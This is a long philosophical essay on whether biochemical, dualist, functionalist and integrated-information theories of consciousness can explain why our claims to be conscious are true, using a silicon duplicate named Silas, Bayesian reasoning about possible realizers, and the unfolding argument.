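Pautz is right that an identity theorist can avoid this particular problem, though he himself isn't one, has no good solution to the problem, and finds it deeply troubling. But we can apply White's test to a biochemical theory without the three assumptions, by asking how probable the theory makes it that our claims to be conscious are true, and whether a rival theory makes it more probable. The question matters only if Silas, unlike the twins in Pautz's example, would lack something important. Otherwise, asking which realizer is conscious is close to asking how to use a word.

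### Ten possible realizers

Suppose that ten different materials could realize the organisation that produces our claims, and that our own brains use one of them. Before considering whether our claims are true, we give a probability of 0.5 to each of two theories:

- On the functional theory, the organisation is enough, so a being with any of the ten realizers is conscious.
- On the "one realizer" theory, exactly one of the ten is conscious, but the theory doesn't specify which.

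If the functional theory is true, our claims to be conscious are certain to be true. If the one-realizer theory is true and we have no reason to favour any of the ten, the probability that our claims are true is only 0.1. Both sides accept that they are in fact true. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the one-realizer theory then becomes

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 0.09.

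It started level with its rival and is now ten times less probable.

A biochemical theorist will object that he claims our realizer is the conscious one, not merely that some one realizer is. This specific theory makes our claims certain to be true, just as the functional theory does. But it is only one of ten specific theories that must share the initial probability of 0.5. If they share it equally, each gets 0.05.

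| Theory | Probability at the start | Probability of our claims being true on the theory | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the ten realizers is conscious | 0.50 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Only our realizer is conscious | 0.05 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Only one of the other nine is conscious | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The result is the same, 0.09. The specific theory avoids the low probability in the third column but has a low one in the second instead.

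The theorist could avoid this loss of probability if he had a reason to favour our realizer from the start. If he gave it half of the initial 0.5, his theory would end at one third. If he gave it all of the 0.5, his theory would end where it began, level with the functional theory, and the truth of our claims could not raise it any higher. His reason can't be that we are conscious and have this realizer, because we are about to use that evidence and he can't count it twice. Showing that carbon is unusually good at forming complicated molecules is not enough either. That would explain why carbon is good at building brains, but not why it would make a brain conscious when another material that did the same job would not.

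The figure of ten is invented, and the result depends on it. With two possible realizers, the probability of the one-realizer theory falls from 0.5 to one third, and with a hundred it falls to about 0.01. It is also unclear how to count realizers. A brain that ran on lithium could count as a different realizer from ours or as a slight variation on it. A theory does better if it allows several realizers to be conscious. If it allows five of the ten, the probability that our claims are true is 0.5. The calculation therefore counts most against theories, like the ion theory, that require something very specific.

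The functional theory also benefits somewhat from how we set up the example. On this theory, the organisation that produces the claims is enough for consciousness, so our claims are certain to be true. Someone who thinks consciousness requires a different function, one that contributes nothing to the claims, would have to explain why we happen to have that function as well.

If evolution could have used only our realizer, that would explain why we have it. But which realizer we have is already a given in the calculation. We are uncertain about which realizer is conscious, and explaining how we came to be made of carbon doesn't resolve that by itself.

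### Whether a necessary truth can be lucky

An identity theorist may object to the figure of 0.1. If water is H₂O, it couldn't have been anything else, and H₂O wasn't picked at random from a list of candidates. Likewise, if Carla's toothache is P, she couldn't have P without the toothache. So there was never a one-in-ten chance that P would turn out to be conscious.

This is correct about chances in the world, but the 0.1 is a degree of belief. The trillionth decimal digit of pi could not have been different either, but someone who doesn't know it should still give a probability of 0.1 to its being a 7. If a friend's theory of pi depends on that digit being a 7, that is a reason to doubt the theory until somebody has looked the digit up. *Consciousness, Harmony, Anthropic Reasoning* makes the same distinction about this family of arguments. In these arguments, luck means how improbable some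 feature of the actual world is before we look at the evidence, not a statistical coincidence among worlds that all exist.

Identity theorists have their own reason to accept degrees of belief of this kind. Papineau (2019), in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, defends a form of physicalism on which we learn that conscious states are physical from evidence rather than by analysing concepts. If we have to learn something from evidence, we can be unsure of it beforehand. Chemists were once unsure what water was made of, and they could sensibly weigh rival hypotheses even though the true one was necessarily true.

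Pautz's own argument also shows that necessity doesn't always remove a coincidence. He considers a view on which experiences are distinct from brain states but follow from them with absolute necessity, so that Carla's brain state could not have occurred without her experience. He adds that, on a suitable theory of causation, such experiences even count as causes of what we say. Yet he thinks the view still leaves the fit between experience and behaviour unexplained, and that this should lower our confidence in it. The identity theorist avoids this particular problem by denying that experiences are distinct from brain states. It wouldn't be enough to say that the two are necessarily connected, or that experiences are causes.

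### The argument from other species

The calculation uses different imagined realizers for one kind of mind. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, reach a related conclusion by considering minds that may exist elsewhere. Their argument has three premises: the universe contains, over its lifetime, at least a thousand species capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation; these species are made of substantially different materials; and some of the species with different materials are conscious. It follows that consciousness does not require our materials.

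Nobody has observed any of these species. For the first premise, Pober and Schwitzgebel rely on the size of the observable universe, which they put at about a trillion galaxies. A thousand technological civilisations would be one per billion galaxies, whereas the median scientific estimate in a recent survey was more than one per galaxy. For the second premise, they draw on research into other possible chemistries of life. Even among carbon-based molecules, thousands of sets of amino acids would do as well, by some measures, as the twenty that life on Earth uses. They concede that silicon probably can't replace carbon as the backbone of life, but it might play a supporting part in living things on worlds with sulphuric acid instead of water.

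The third premise rests on what Pober and Schwitzgebel call the Copernican Principle of Consciousness. Cosmologists assume, until they have evidence otherwise, that we don't occupy a special position in the universe. Pober and Schwitzgebel make the same default assumption about consciousness among behaviourally sophisticated species. If we were among the very few conscious ones, we would be "suspiciously, inexplicably lucky". They roughly stipulate that we would be strikingly lucky if only 2 per cent of such species were conscious, but less so if 20 per cent were. If at least 200 of the thousand are conscious, it would be surprising for all of them to share our chemistry unless something about it were special.

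Like the ten-realizer calculation, this argument counts against theories on which our own consciousness would have been unlikely. If we think of ourselves as a sophisticated species picked at random, we are ten times as likely to be conscious on a theory where 20 per cent of such species are conscious as on one where 2 per cent are.

But the Copernican argument doesn't require a functional duplicate. Pober and Schwitzgebel agree with Cao, Godfrey-Smith and Block that we probably couldn't replace a neuron with a silicon chip that did everything relevant. They allow that humanlike consciousness may need something very like human neurons, and argue only that other kinds of consciousness could exist in other materials. If Silas were impossible, the Coherence Test would fail, but their argument would survive. The identity reply doesn't answer their argument either, because the argument isn't about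 what causes anyone's claims. A scientist on a world of sulphuric acid could equally identify consciousness with her own chemistry, and point out that this chemistry causes everything she says about her experiences.

The argument is weaker in other respects, because it depends on estimates about life elsewhere and has less force against broad theories than against narrow ones. If consciousness needs electrochemical signalling of some kind, as Block speculates, many alien species might have such signalling. The conclusion also leaves open which materials can support consciousness. Pober thinks we should assume that present computer chips can't until we have a reason to think otherwise, but Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to rule them out once we accept that our own material isn't required.

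A further objection to both this argument and the ten-realizer calculation is that if we weren't conscious, we wouldn't be there to experience our bad luck. Some philosophers would conclude that finding ourselves conscious can't be evidence about how common consciousness is, just as a fisherman whose net lets small fish through can't conclude from his catch that the lake has none. But human beings would exist on either theory, and they would be asking the same questions aloud. If we can think of ourselves as members of a species that might not have been conscious, then our being conscious is evidence for theories on which such species usually are; if we can think of ourselves only as conscious beings, it is not. Neither the identity reply nor the calculation settles which way of thinking is right.

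## Replies from evolution, direct acquaintance and the meaning of "conscious"

A biochemical theorist might accept that the identity reply doesn't explain why Carla's chemistry should be the conscious kind and Silas's not. He can still look for a connection between her claims and her consciousness in the history of her species, in the fact that every human shares her chemistry, or in her direct contact with her own toothache. Or he could argue that no further connection is needed, because each speaker's word "conscious" refers to that speaker's own kind of state.

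### Evolution

Nerve cells build themselves out of food, repair themselves and change with use, and a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Animals with such cells did well, and in our ancestors the cells came to support attention, memory and eventually speech, including talk about experience. So natural selection produced both the chemistry and the talk about experience, which would explain why they go together, just as the clockmaker explains why Leibniz's two clocks agree. Block's remarks about comb jellies would support a reply of this kind.

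But a process can select things that have a feature without selecting them for that feature. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this with a child's toy, a tube divided into levels by sheets with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. The tube contains balls of several sizes, and each size has its own colour. Shaking the toy lets only the smallest balls, which are green, reach the bottom. They get there because of their size, so small red balls would get there too.

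In the same way, our chemistry spread because of what it did. If a different chemistry had done the same things with fewer resources on another planet, selection there would have favoured that one. Creatures with that chemistry would also say that they were conscious, and they could give the evolutionary reply word for word, since their chemistry and their claims would have a common cause too. According to the ion theory, they would all be wrong. So selection can explain why we have our chemistry, but not why ours is the conscious one.

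In Tomasik's dialogue, his opponent makes a related reply, suggesting that evolution hard-wired our intuition that we have experiences, as it may have hard-wired our trust in *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer "the path is slippery" from "if it has rained, the path is slippery" and "it has rained". Tomasik answers that animals who follow this rule survive better because it is sound, so its soundness helps explain why they trust it. But a property with no functional consequences couldn't help anyone survive, so its presence couldn't explain why anyone believes in it.

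Unlike the property Tomasik has in mind, ions have effects, and selection can favour those effects. But selection can't be affected by whether the ions, apart from anything they do, make an animal conscious.

A defender might say that consciousness itself was useful, because pain made our ancestors pull their hands out of the fire. If pain is the biochemical state P, then selection did favour pain. But an animal with a different state in the same role would have pulled its hand out just as quickly. If the defender says no other state could have filled the role, he denies premise 3, and his theory becomes hard to tell apart from tethered functionalism.

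The reply would be stronger if evolution had given us a detector for the right chemistry, and we claimed to be conscious only when it found some. But all of Carla's ancestors had the chemistry, so a detector would always have given the same result and wasted energy. There is also no sign that we have one. Aristotle could presumably tell when he had a toothache, even though he thought that the brain cooled the blood.

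Still, evolution does explain why we can expect the next human we meet to have the same chemistry as the last, which makes another reply possible.

### Claims that are reliable where people make them

A biochemical theorist can grant that claims to be conscious would be wrong in beings without B, but reply that no human lacks B. On this theory, such claims still accompany consciousness in humans, and perhaps that is all the reliability we need. Similarly, a mercury thermometer stops working at about −39 °C, when the mercury freezes, but it is still reliable in Lisbon, where it never gets that cold.

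In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers considers a reply like this on behalf of dualists, based on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. Reliabilism gives the result a defender wants, because a conscious person's judgments about experience are generally true and an unconscious twin's are generally false.

Chalmers rejects the reply as too weak. If only a reliable process supported my belief that I am conscious, I couldn't rule out that the process had failed this time. We accept this for chairs, because we can know that there is a chair in the room without being certain of it. But he thinks we are certain that we are conscious. He points out that philosophers who invent sceptical scenarios, such as a brain in a vat, always leave the victim's experiences unchanged. A scenario full of flashing yellow and green lights and deafening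 noise wouldn't worry you, because you could tell at once that it wasn't your situation.

A biochemical theorist doesn't have to promise certainty, though. It is enough if researchers can trust a volunteer who says that her tooth aches, and they can if the theory is true. This answers part of the charge in step 5, because scientists can accept the theory without throwing away everything that people have told them about their experiences.

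It is harder to see how anyone could find out that the theory is true. Manufacturers test thermometers in melting ice and boiling water, and we know that mercury fails in extreme cold because other instruments still work there. Nobody has another instrument for detecting consciousness. The theorist says that claims to be conscious are reliable in beings with B, but his evidence that those beings are conscious comes from claims of the same kind. In a society of beings like Silas, a theorist could declare silicon speakers reliable on the same grounds, and neither theorist would have an independent check on the claims he relies on.

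The reply also depends on which speakers exist. Suppose the ion theory is true, no functional duplicates exist, and eight billion humans say they are conscious. Every speaker is then right. If engineers build eight billion duplicates who say the same, only half the speakers are right, and if they build 72 billion, only one in ten is.

A defender can answer that these figures combine two processes. Claims that come from Carla's organisation *in living neurons* are still right every time, and Carla can confirm with an X-ray that she isn't made of silicon. But we can describe the process behind any belief broadly or narrowly, and reliabilists have long struggled to say which description counts, a difficulty they call the generality problem. Here, the defender's only reason for choosing the narrow description is that he already thinks the neurons matter.

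He also can't be sure that speakers made of other materials are merely hypothetical. The alien species in Pober and Schwitzgebel's argument don't have to be exact duplicates of us to make claims like ours.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman described a man driving through a district where, unknown to him, most of the barns are fake. He happens to look at a real one and thinks, "That's a barn." He is right and his eyesight is fine, but many philosophers deny that he *knows* it is a barn, because he could so easily have been looking at a fake. If Carla's knowledge worked like this, a factory on another continent could stop her knowing that her tooth aches just by starting to make duplicates. That is hard to believe, and a defender can take it as a sign that her knowledge never depended on reliability.

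### Knowing an experience by having it

According to Chalmers, Carla's pain itself justifies her belief that she is in pain. She doesn't work it out by noticing that she is complaining. If her toothache vanished or turned into a tickle, she would lose her main reason for believing that her tooth aches. Following Bertrand Russell and others, Chalmers calls her relation to the experience "acquaintance", which is more primitive than belief. She may have a dull ache all morning without thinking about it, and may even misjudge it if something distracts her.

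Critics often object that an unconscious twin would say the same thing. Chalmers answers, "So what?" In his view, the twin's words show only that other people can't be certain that he is conscious. He still has the experience itself as evidence, which the twin does not.

In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, Chalmers (2003) called his earlier treatment of these problems "at best suboptimal" and gave a more ambitious account, in which an experience can be part of the belief about it. His main example is Mary, a scientist invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has only ever seen black and white. She then leaves her room, sees something red, attends to the quality of her experience and thinks, "This experience is R."

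Chalmers argues that the quality of Mary's experience itself gives her concept R its content. R doesn't mean "whatever red things usually cause in people", because she could have thought about that in her room. It doesn't mean "this quality, whatever it is" either, since she has learned something definite about what the quality is like. To support his view, Chalmers imagines Inverted Mary, who has the same physical make-up but sees red things the way Mary sees green ones. When Inverted Mary leaves her room, she forms a different belief, "This experience is G." The two women's brains match, so the difference in their beliefs must come from their experiences.

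Chalmers pictures the concept as having a slot, which the quality fills. On this picture, a belief of this direct kind can't be false, because the quality in the slot is the one Mary is attending to. Height doesn't fill a slot in this way. If a two-metre box looks one metre tall, you will form the idea of something one metre tall, because the box's height can affect your idea only through how tall it looks.

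But a belief that couldn't have been false can still be unjustified. If you correctly guess that a mathematical statement is true, your belief couldn't have been false, but you have no reason to hold it. Chalmers therefore says that Mary's acquaintance with the quality justifies her belief.

In a twin with no experience, the slot is there but nothing fills it. Chalmers thinks the twin's concept is most plausibly empty, so her "belief" is either false or has no content. He uses this against Shoemaker, whose argument assumes that a conscious being and its unconscious duplicate would have the same beliefs about experience. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers had mainly argued that the same belief could be justified in one and unjustified in the other, but he now denies that they share the belief.

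A biochemical theorist can use this account, although Chalmers thinks that Silas would be conscious. B would supply the quality that fills the slot in Carla, while Silas's slot would stay empty. If so, step 4 is false of judgments, because their content varies with consciousness even when function stays the same.

But Chalmers limits the claim to direct beliefs, and most of our beliefs about experience aren't direct. "I am in pain" applies a concept that the speaker already had, and she can apply it wrongly, as when someone who expects a burn briefly mistakes a cold sensation for a hot one. He also says that no expression in our public language distinctively captures a direct concept. So Carla can't fully put into words the one belief she can't be wrong about. What she tells the dentist expresses a different belief, and a researcher has access only to what she says.

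Carla's words, and the physical part of the judgment behind them, also have a match in Silas, whether or not anything fills the slot. Tomasik's opponent replies that "I" includes both a body and a set of experiences, and that the whole of me knows that I am conscious. Tomasik answers that only the physical, functional part does anything, so its agreement with the rest looks like a coincidence. He quotes Chalmers, who concedes that if epiphenomenalism is true, and consciousness has no physical effects, the relation between consciousness and our reports of it seems "something of a lucky coincidence". Biochemical theorists usually aren't epiphenomenalists, since B has effects, but they still face the coincidence, because on their theory Carla's words would be the same if another state played B's causal role and her slot were empty.

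A defender might prefer to treat Carla's judgment as purely functional, and say that she and Silas make the same judgment about different things. An argument in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience* by Shabasson (2024) makes this risky. Shabasson describes a chamber that can make you wrong about your own experiences for ten minutes. On one setting, you are in agony, but your awareness presents it as intense pleasure, and you remember it afterwards as pleasure. On the other, you have intense pleasure that you take for agony. Shabasson bets that you would choose the setting with the hidden agony. If you would, then what it is like for you depends only on how your awareness presents things, not on the supposed experience behind it.

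The example can't establish Shabasson's conclusion that consciousness, as philosophers usually conceive it, is an illusion. We are tempted to choose the hidden agony because we imagine that being presented with pleasure would itself feel pleasant. If the chamber merely made you *believe* that you were enjoying yourself, many people would refuse to go in.

The example is still a problem for the defender. If Silas shares all of Carla's awareness of her toothache, and this awareness determines what the toothache is like, then Silas has a toothache too. To avoid that result, the defender must say the awareness itself depends on the chemistry, which brings him back to Chalmers's slot.

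Acquaintance also gives Carla no information about ions. It makes her certain that she is conscious, which the critic has never doubted. The calculation with ten possible realizers assumed that our claims are true, so the more certain she is that she is conscious, the safer that assumption becomes.

### What the word "conscious" refers to

People used the word "water" long before they knew about hydrogen and oxygen, but on a common view the word referred to H₂O all along, because that was what their lakes and cups contained. On Twin Earth, an imagined planet where a different liquid fills the lakes, "water" refers to that liquid. Speakers on both planets can be right when they say "there is water in this glass", although they are talking about different liquids.

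Perhaps what "conscious" refers to depends on the states its speakers apply it to. Human beings apply it to states like P, so in our language it would refer to something biochemical. Silas applies it to silicon states, so his word would refer to those. When a human being and Silas each say "I am conscious", both would be right, and both claims would be connected with what they report. A biochemical theorist who accepts this can still say that Silas isn't conscious in our sense of the word, but no longer has to say that Silas is mistaken.

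The philosopher Katalin Balog relied on a similar idea in an argument against dualism. According to Chalmers, her argument requires that an unconscious duplicate speak truly when it says that it is phenomenally conscious. He finds this implausible because if one duplicate in a world without experience said that felt qualities exist and another said that they don't, the one who denied them would be closer to the truth. He allows that a duplicate could truly say "I have regained consciousness" in a looser, everyday sense. But in a philosophical discussion, the duplicate would insist that he meant something more than his abilities to discriminate and report, and Chalmers thinks we should believe him.

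He also sees a difference from the water case. Two people on the two planets can be duplicates only while they are ignorant of chemistry. Once one learns that the liquid on their planet is H₂O and the other learns the formula of the liquid on theirs, they think and say different things. But Mary and Inverted Mary remain duplicates even after learning exactly what their experiences are like. The nature of an experience doesn't seem to be hidden from someone who uses the word for it, as a chemical formula can be.

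This depends on Chalmers's account of how we think about experience. Papineau lists several rival accounts, which compare concepts of experience to the ability to recognise something, to words like "this", or to quotation marks. If Carla's concept works like the word "this", then Silas's concept presumably picks out his own state, just as "this" picks out whatever he points at. So a biochemical theorist can defend the reply about meaning by choosing one of these rival accounts, but can't then also rely on Chalmers's empty slot.

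The reply also implies that the truth of Silas's claim may depend on who taught him to talk. What a person's word refers to often depends on how others use it. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms when he says "elm", because he defers to experts. If Silas learned English from Carla, his word "conscious" may likewise refer to the human state, which would make his claim false, though it would be true if he grew up among silicon speakers. But whether he is suffering in the dentist's chair can't depend on who taught him to talk.

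### Whether the concept can settle the matter

The meaning of "conscious" may not settle whether the word applies to Silas. In *Theories of Consciousness*, Papineau argues that our general concept of consciousness is too vague to decide such cases. He has no doubt that pain is real and that it is a physical property, in a broad sense that includes functional properties. But he has doubts about what pain, the taste of chocolate and the sight of an elephant are all supposed to share.

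Scientists who investigated water had samples of it and knew roughly what it does. Those who investigated temperature knew that it rises when something absorbs heat, evens out between objects in contact and makes liquids boil, so they looked for a quantity that behaves this way. Papineau thinks that with consciousness we have little more than samples, which are the states we can recognise in ourselves and recreate in imagination. Suppose that in humans all of these states involve oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz in the sensory cortex, and that they all play a certain representational role. Our concept of consciousness does not determine whether we should look for the oscillations or the role in a different kind of creature.

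People may feel sure there must be an answer because they think of introspection as a search for states with a special spark. Papineau compares this to a naive view of television, on which some events have a special glow that cameras detect. In fact, any event can appear on the screen if someone points a connected camera at it. He thinks our conscious states may likewise have nothing special in common except their connection to introspection and imagination.

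On this view, it is unclear whether Silas is conscious. His states have the same connections as Carla's, so the comparison with television suggests that he lacks nothing. But Papineau won't define consciousness by these connections, because a baby or a cat might feel pain without being able to think about it. Once we drop that definition, he says, we have no other way to tell where the boundary lies. If he is right, "Is Silas conscious?" may have no definite answer, however much science we do. It would then be wrong for the biochemical theorist to say that Silas definitely isn't conscious, or for a functionalist to say that he definitely is.

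Papineau does allow that we know one thing consciousness does, which is to register in our awareness of ourselves. The Coherence Test starts from that link. A critic could use the link to extend the concept of consciousness to Silas, whose awareness of himself has the same organisation as Carla's, and leave the cat's case undecided. But that would be a decision about how to sharpen a vague concept, and a biochemical theorist could sharpen it differently.

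### Why it would matter which state we have

Suppose he does sharpen it differently, and everyone agrees that "conscious" refers to P. The dentist's drill slips and damages the part of Silas that corresponds to the nerve in Carla's tooth. He screams, begs the dentist to stop and dreads his next appointment. The fact that the English word "pain" refers to a state of carbon-based cells would hardly justify carrying on. Similarly, a thirsty visitor to Twin Earth loses nothing by drinking the liquid there if it does everything that water does, even though our word "water" doesn't refer to it.

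So the biochemical theorist faces the same choice as with Pautz's "ersatz-experiences". If P hurts and Silas's state doesn't, the meaning of "conscious" no longer helps the theorist, because Silas is wrong about whether he is suffering. If Silas's state lacks nothing important, the theory gives us no reason to treat him differently from Carla.

The material may still matter. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel writes that we can't entirely rule out that carbon is the right stuff and silicon isn't. *From cacophony to hierarchy* warns that if we wrongly deny that an AI system is conscious, it may suffer greatly without legal protection, and that if we wrongly call it conscious, we may divert resources from people and animals who need them.

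Papineau suggests asking whether a creature has pains, since our concept of pain is less vague than our concept of consciousness. He guesses that cows definitely feel pain, that there may be no fact of the matter about lobsters, and that things are even less settled for creatures from other planets or from our technological future. This helps only with experiences that we have concepts for, and a bat's experience of echolocation may not be one of them. He says he isn't sure how to go further. If the concept of consciousness does leave Silas's case open, we will have to decide how to treat him on other grounds, and the fact that humans used the word "conscious" first isn't a good one.

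The four replies attack different parts of the argument, and each has its own cost:

| Reply | What it attacks | What accepting it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution gave us both the chemistry and the claims | The charge in step 5 that our claims are right only by accident; premise 3, if no other material could do the work | It remains unexplained why this chemistry is the conscious one; if no other material could do the work, the theory is hard to tell apart from a functional one |
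| Human claims are reliable because all humans have B | The conclusion in step 5 that the theory undercuts the evidence from human reports | Those reports can't show that B matters, and the reliability is in doubt if duplicates exist |
| We know our experiences by having them | Step 4, as applied to judgments; step 5, as applied to a person's own evidence | What people say is still the same with or without consciousness, and a researcher has only what they say |
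| "Conscious" refers to each speaker's own kind of state | The assumption behind steps 4 and 5 that the duplicate's claim is false | The theorist must find another reason why our state matters morally and the duplicate's doesn't, or accept that both matter |

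## Checking the test on other theories of consciousness

A biochemical theorist can also reply that every other theory has the same problem. If dualism and functionalism also imply that our claims to be conscious are true by accident, the Coherence Test gives us no reason to prefer them to the biochemical theory. A critic therefore also has to ask, for each rival theory, what causes these claims and whether that cause could work in the same way without consciousness.

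### Dualism and the zombie's books

Dualism looks even more vulnerable to the test than the ion theory, which is awkward because Chalmers, who named the test, is a dualist. Ions at least have physical effects, but if epiphenomenalism is true, Carla's toothache doesn't help to move her lips.

Philosophers often discuss this by imagining zombies, which are atom-for-atom copies of people that obey the same physical laws but have no consciousness. Unlike Silas, who is made of different materials, Carla's zombie twin is physically identical to her. Chalmers thinks zombies are logically possible, though our laws of nature rule them out, and he concludes that consciousness isn't physical. Many philosophers disagree. In a survey that Tomasik cites, 16 per cent of philosophers found zombies inconceivable, and only about 23 per cent thought them metaphysically possible.

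In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers imagines his own zombie twin, who also sits at a computer writing chapters about the mysteries of consciousness. Something physical must explain each of the twin's keystrokes, and since the two brains match, the same thing explains the real Chalmers's keystrokes. It seems to follow that one could explain everything he has written about consciousness without mentioning consciousness. He calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgment. He accepts that a dualist has to deal with it, but doesn't think it is obviously fatal to dualism.

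The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that if a zombie would write the same books, the dualist has to believe in two unrelated things, a consciousness that does nothing and a physical process that makes people write about consciousness. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, Yudkowsky asks why the dualist doesn't say that the redness of red acts on the narrative in our heads and makes us talk about it. Descartes believed something like that, and Yudkowsky rejects his view too but thinks it is simpler.

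This is a good objection to epiphenomenalism, but it doesn't show that every dualist fails the Coherence Test. The test concerns what could happen under our laws of nature, and zombies could exist only under other laws. Chalmers holds that our laws tie consciousness to functional organisation, so anything organised like Carla, including Silas, has experiences. On this view, Carla's organisation produces both her toothache and her complaint, and a common cause is one of the connections the test allows. A dualist who thought the laws tied consciousness to ions would fail the test, as the ion theorist does.

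Chalmers still needs luck, but at an earlier stage, in which laws hold. The laws could have tied consciousness to something else, or there could have been no such laws, and people would still have written the same books. This is like the problem of the ten realizers, with laws in place of materials. The more laws a dualist thinks equally likely at the start, the more the truth of our claims counts against dualism as a whole. Pautz's example of the oranges raises the same difficulty about what our experiences are like.

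A dualist who agrees with Descartes can say that the toothache itself acts on Carla's brain and makes her complain. If we give up causal closure, this view seems to pass the test, but only if nothing unconscious could do what the mind does. Tomasik asks why it would help for the "consciousness stuff" to be something beyond function if we know about it only through what it does. Suppose Carla's mind sends certain signals to her brain. An unconscious device that sent the same signals would make her say the same things, so the toothache would be like the love letter on the kitchen scale.

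### How each theory explains what we know

Tomasik reached his verdict for functionalism by asking how each theory explains both the brain's belief that it is conscious and the experience of feeling conscious. A functionalist explains both together, because the process by which the brain learns about itself is the experience. On Descartes's view, the experience informs the brain, though physics already seems to explain what the neurons do. An epiphenomenalist has to suppose that the brain reaches the belief by itself and that a separate experience matches it. Neutral monists think that everything physical has an underlying nature that is neither physical nor mental. Tomasik asks why this nature should lead brains to believe, correctly, that they are conscious. Idealists think that only thoughts exist and that the physical world is a pattern in them. The laws governing this pattern would have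 to be as complicated as the physical world, so idealism is less simple than it sounds.

The comparison is useful because it separates the belief from the experience and requires each theory to explain how they are linked. But it is less fair to identity theory and functionalism. Tomasik treats identity theory as dualism in disguise because it leaves a gap between our concept of pain and our concept of a brain process. An identity theorist will answer that two concepts can pick out one thing, as "Cicero" and "Tully" do. The functionalist's single process explains the experience only if we already agree that the process is the experience. Tomasik replies that equating them is at least as plausible as adding something else, and that Newton and Leibniz might have found it just as absurd to explain the universe without God.

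He also considers a dualist who says that we discover our consciousness by reasoning, as we discover truths of mathematics, so consciousness doesn't have to affect us. But a zombie would follow the same reasoning to the same conclusion and be wrong. And most people feel that they are conscious without having worked through an argument. Tomasik repeats Daniel Dennett's comparison to someone who claims that every cylinder of a car engine contains fourteen gremlins that have no effect on anything. Nobody could have a reason to believe this. A dualist can answer that we aren't acquainted with gremlins as we are with our experiences, but this answer relies on the reply from acquaintance and has the same drawbacks.

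### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies an experience with a causal structure. It is neither a biochemical nor a functionalist theory. Roughly, a system is conscious if its parts affect one another so that the whole constrains its own past and future states in a way that no division into separate parts could account for. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how integrated the system is in this sense.

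Albantakis and Tononi (2021), in *What we are is more than what we do*, say consciousness is a matter of "being" rather than "doing". They accept that a silicon brain with nearly the same causal structure as ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. On their view, Silas is conscious if his parts affect one another physically as Carla's neurons do. But they think an ordinary computer would divide into many small pieces with no meaningful structure, whatever program it ran. If such a computer calculated what Carla's neurons would do and sent the results to a body, the body would say that its tooth ached, but according to IIT nobody would feel anything.

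In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued against theories of this kind with the "unfolding argument". It relies on the difference between a recurrent network, in which signals can loop back, and a feedforward network, in which they only move forward. IIT requires feedback, so a purely feedforward network has a Φ of zero.

A bedside lamp with one button shows how unfolding works. Each press switches the lamp on if it was off, and off if it was on. Let *xₜ* be 1 if someone presses the button in second *t*, and 0 otherwise. Let *sₜ* be 1 if the lamp is on afterwards. Then

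*sₜ* = *sₜ₋₁* ⊕ *xₜ*,

where ⊕ gives 1 when exactly one of the two numbers is 1. A single unit can do this by feeding its last output back into itself. But for three seconds, three units in a row can do it without any loop:

*s₁* = *s₀* ⊕ *x₁*, *s₂* = *s₁* ⊕ *x₂*, *s₃* = *s₂* ⊕ *x₃*.

There are eight ways to press or not press the button over three seconds, and the two circuits give the same result for each one. We add a fourth unit to cover a fourth second.

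One can treat a larger network in the same way, by making a new copy of all its units for each step. Nobody could do this to a brain. With 86 billion neurons and steps of a millisecond, an hour of Carla's life would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ units. But the argument only requires that such a network be possible in principle. It then runs as follows:

1. Researchers test theories of consciousness against what people say and do.
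2. For any recurrent network, there is a feedforward network with the same inputs and outputs over a finite time.
3. No report could therefore distinguish the two networks.
4. IIT implies that one may be conscious and that the other is not.
5. Either the reports show that both are conscious, and IIT is false, or the reports don't settle the matter, and nobody can test what IIT says about them.

Albantakis and Tononi accept the second step but warn that it may not always be feasible in practice. They conclude from this step that behaviour is a poor guide to consciousness.

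### Carla's loops

The Coherence Test requires a closer match than the unfolding argument does, because inner states must match as well as outputs. An unfolded network can meet much of this requirement. In the lamp, *s₂* has the same value whether a looped unit or a second unit produces it, and it leads to *s₃* by the same rule. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) describes an even closer match, in which two systems go through the same states in the same order but differ in integrated information because their components interact in different ways.

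So IIT allows a being to go through all of Carla's states and end by complaining of toothache, while feeling nothing. Silas's case is the same, except that the difference is in the chemistry instead of the wiring. A defender of IIT can reply that the loops in Carla's brain carry the signals behind her complaint. But that is the identity reply, and it has the same weakness, because the complaint doesn't depend on whether loops or extra units carry the signals.

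One of IIT's predictions shows how this could matter in humans. According to Albantakis, changing the connections within the conscious part of the brain should change a person's experience even if no neuron's activity changes, and researchers can test this on people. But people report their experiences through neural activity, so if that activity stayed exactly the same, their reports would too. An experiment could therefore detect the change in experience only if the new connections eventually altered some neurons' activity.

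Defenders of IIT have better replies than defenders of the ion theory. Albantakis describes simulations in which simple agents with small neural networks evolved over many generations. Their integrated information increased when the environment was complex enough and the networks were under biological constraints. Loops might help because a looped network can reuse the same units. If nearly every speaker that evolution could produce has loops, it is no great coincidence that we have them.

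That doesn't explain why looped wiring should be the conscious kind, but IIT's defenders have an answer to this too. They identify the essential features of experience, such as its unity, and then ask what a physical system would need in order to have them. If this worked, they would have a reason to favour our kind of structure before considering whether our claims are true. The ion theorist had no such reason. But Kleiner and Hoel point out that facts about experience don't seem to determine IIT's physical requirements uniquely. And people identify the features of experience by introspection, as an unfolded twin of Tononi would. He would report that his experience was unified and base the same theory on it.

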